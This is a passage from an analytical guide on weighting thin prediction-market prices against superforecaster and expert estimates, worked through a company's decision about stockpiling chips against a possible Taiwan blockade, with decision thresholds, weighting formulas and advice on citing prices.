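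The usual formula also causes a problem for rare events, because it multiplies the log-odds by a constant, which moves every probability away from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremeness from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, they would call a 40% forecast of rain more extreme than a 30% one, although 40% is closer to 50%.

The company would get opposite results from the two versions. The table uses a constant of √3, or about 1.73, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues adopted for an AI forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

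| Adjustment | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Away from 50% | 0.2% |
| Away from the 2% base rate | 3.7% |

Alur and colleagues found that pushing forecasts away from 50% improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on one set of 498 questions. But the largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so this result is not evidence for adjusting a 3% forecast the same way.

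Theory also gives little support for making the average more extreme. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, within its model, a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to improve an average than to harm it, but going from 2.9% to 0.2% is not a small adjustment. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises such techniques as ad hoc repairs to an average based on the wrong model. For rare political events, a planner should leave the average unadjusted.

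### Step 7: see whether the decision changes

A precaution pays for itself on average when the probability is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent if the event happened

Suppose the company can stockpile chips for $1 million and would save $40 million in a blockade. The threshold is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. If the stockpile costs $1.2 million, the threshold is 3%.

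| Calculation | Result | Buy if the threshold is 2.5%? | Buy if it is 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted price | 2.9% | Yes | No |
| Raw price | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| No market | 2.8% | Yes | No |
| Equal weights | 3.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecaster and expert weights swapped | 3.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary weighted average | 3.1% | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 2.5%, the company should buy the chips under any of these calculations. Only a much larger correction to the prediction market's price would change that. Cutting the price to 0.8%, as Le's Kalshi results suggest, would lower the combined estimate to 2.2%, which is below the threshold.

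At 3%, the market price can change the decision. If the other estimates and the weights stay the same, the company should buy only if the adjusted price is above about 3.8%. Plausible corrections give prices from 0.8% to 4.9%, so the market can't settle whether to buy.

A close call like this costs little to get wrong. Buying the $1.2 million stockpile gains $120,000 on average if the true chance is 3.3%, and loses $40,000 if it is 2.9%. Much more money depends on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. Buying loses $400,000 on average if the superforecasters are right about 2%, and gains $800,000 if the experts are right about 5%. The company would do better to find out why those two groups disagree than to keep refining the market price.

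This step is least safe for catastrophes. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and every estimate in the case is at least 20 times higher. Treating the decision as obvious assumes that the sources' estimates can distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.05% one, and none of the sources has a track record that shows this.

### Where the weights come from

A source deserves more weight if its errors are small, and less if they overlap with the errors of the others. For two unbiased forecasts, the weight on the market that gives the lowest expected squared error is:

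w = (1 − ρr) ÷ (1 + r² − 2ρr)

Here r is the market's typical error divided by the other forecast's, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If w is negative, the market gets no weight.

| Market's typical error | Errors unrelated | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other forecast's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

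Nobody has measured r or ρ for small markets on rare political events. Alur and colleagues came closest when they calculated which mix of the market price and their AI system's forecast would have had the best Brier score. The best weight on the market price was 0.14 for ForecastBench questions from platforms such as Manifold, and 0.67 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.80) for busier markets, which all settled in April and May 2025.

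The weight of 0.14 is the best available support for the company's 0.2, because the AI system was about as accurate as superforecasters on those questions. But the estimate comes from only 76 questions, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.58. The system also seems to have been given the prices beforehand, since its Brier score of 0.075 matches that of the version that had them. Without them it scored 0.085, so the prices had probably improved its forecasts before the researchers calculated the weight.

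The evidence is better for giving superforecasters more weight than the market. They beat the platforms' prices on ForecastBench, and in *Crowd Prediction Systems* small elite groups beat ordinary crowds about three times their size. The evidence for ranking superforecasters above experts depends on the subject. Political experts have often overstated the chance of bad events, but AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress in the 2022 tournament. For a question that depends mainly on technology, the company could reasonably swap the weights it gives superforecasters and experts.

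| Choice | What the evidence supports | What is judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Market at 0.2 | A low weight against a good panel | The exact figure |
| Superforecasters at 0.5 | More weight than the market | Whether this holds for a 2% risk |
| Experts at 0.3 | Less weight than superforecasters on most politics | The size of the gap |
| Price cut from 6% to 3% | Lowering it | Halving it |

A planner who doesn't trust these judgments can use equal weights. *TimeSeek* (2026), which compares AI forecasters with market prices, notes that simple averages can hold up well when the chosen weights might be wrong.

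### When the market deserves more weight, or almost none

A market deserves more weight when it is active, has many traders, settles soon and has no up-to-date rival. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested language models on 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi due to close within two weeks. Every model did worse than the market. The test excluded questions priced below 10% or above 90%, so the result is weak evidence about rare events, even at that short horizon.

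Trading volume may be a better guide to accuracy for long-running questions than for short ones. Asterisk found that higher volume went with better accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket, but only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Both platforms use real money, and their markets have far higher volumes than most Manifold markets.

If the superforecasters' estimate is six months old and a hundred people have traded since the last big news, a weight of 0.5 on the market seems reasonable. The bias correction then matters much more. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the company's combined estimate is 2.9% using the adjusted market price and 4.2% using the raw price.

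The market price should get close to zero weight if only a handful of people have traded, if nobody has traded since important news, or if the contract covers a different event from the one in question. The same applies if the superforecasters saw the price before answering, because their estimate already includes it.

Even a market that passes these checks may add nothing if a very good forecast already exists. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 weekly Polymarket markets on American flu hospitalisations with FluSight, a combined forecast from many research teams. By both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the best mix of the two gave the market no weight. On a third measure the market got 18% of the weight, but the improvement was negligible.

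The flu markets were thin by Polymarket's standards, with about $15,000 to $25,000 in bets a week, and some of their prices were impossible. In the earliest market, traders gave a nearly 8% chance that the total would end up below the number already reached. But FluSight's teams have years of data and get new figures every week, and a panel forecasting a blockade has nothing comparable. Zero weight is therefore a less obvious choice for a political market.

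### What to do about a sudden price move

Suppose the price of the blockade market jumps from 6% to 20% overnight. If the company halves the new price and puts it into the formula, its combined estimate rises from 2.9% to 3.7%, which is enough to justify the $1.2 million stockpile. One trader could cause that jump by spending about 25 mana in the constant-product market described earlier.

The company should treat the jump as a reason to look for news. It can read the comments, see whether one person made the trade, and check other forecasting sites. If it learns that Chinese ships are gathering near Taiwan's ports, it should tell the superforecasters and experts and ask them to update their forecasts. Also factoring in the higher price would partly count the same news twice. If the company finds nothing, the old price is the better input, because even random trades can move Manifold's prices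 for weeks.

Checking takes about an hour and is occasionally useful. In June 2025 many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week. According to Asterisk, seven American bombers were already on their way.

A quiet market is much weaker evidence that nothing is happening. Asterisk found that markets help people follow risks already in the news, but saw no sign that they detect new ones. In December 2021, a week before the Omicron variant hit, a Kalshi contract on whether Germany's COVID cases would pass 35,000 traded at 3%, and it settled as YES. Kalshi's COVID markets at the time averaged only $8,000 in volume.

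### Is a thin price better than one analyst's guess?

A small market's price is often more accurate than one analyst's judgment, particularly if the analyst hasn't looked up a base rate. The price combines several people's views, which usually helps. In Alur and colleagues' tests, the average of ten forecasts from the same AI system had a Brier score of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single forecast (lower is better). In the much busier markets studied in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, prices were more accurate than even the plain average of many people's forecasts.

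The planner can average the analyst's estimate and the market price instead of choosing between them. If both are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an expected squared error a quarter lower than either alone. This works only if the analyst makes the estimate before seeing the price.

The argument against publishing a price from a thinly traded market is that it looks more precise than it is. Readers who see a risk reported as 6% may think somebody has measured it to the nearest percentage point. Maresca notes that under Manski's assumptions, a price gives only a range for traders' average belief, and that range is wide when the price is low.

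If every trader stakes the same amount, a market balances at 6% when 6% of the traders think the chance is higher than that and 94% think it is lower. The traders' average belief could then be anywhere from about 0.4% to about 11.6%. It is lowest if the first group is barely above 6% and everyone else is at zero (0.06 × 6%), and highest if the first group is certain the event will happen and everyone else is just below 6% (0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 6%). Real traders vary their stakes, so the true range is probably narrower, but the price alone doesn't show by how much.

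This objection is stronger for published scenarios than for internal planning, because readers, unlike a planner who has screened the market, don't know how rough the number is. A price from a thinly traded market can therefore be good enough for an internal estimate but not good enough to publish on its own.

### How to cite a price

A published price needs to come with the date, the exact event, the number of traders and a note that they bet play money. Two sentences are enough for Manifold's shorter Taiwan market: "On 9 May 2026, 24 people betting play money on Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2027 at 7%. Prices on wars tend to run too high." Writing only "prediction markets give a 7% chance of war" makes one small market sound like several and leaves readers no way to judge it.

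Anyone who adjusts the market price should publish both the original and adjusted prices, so that readers can apply a different correction. They should also round the combined estimate and show how far the sources disagree. The company could write "about 3%, from estimates of 2% to 5%", and add that the weights are its own judgment. If removing the market would change neither the estimate nor the decision, it is simplest to leave the price out.
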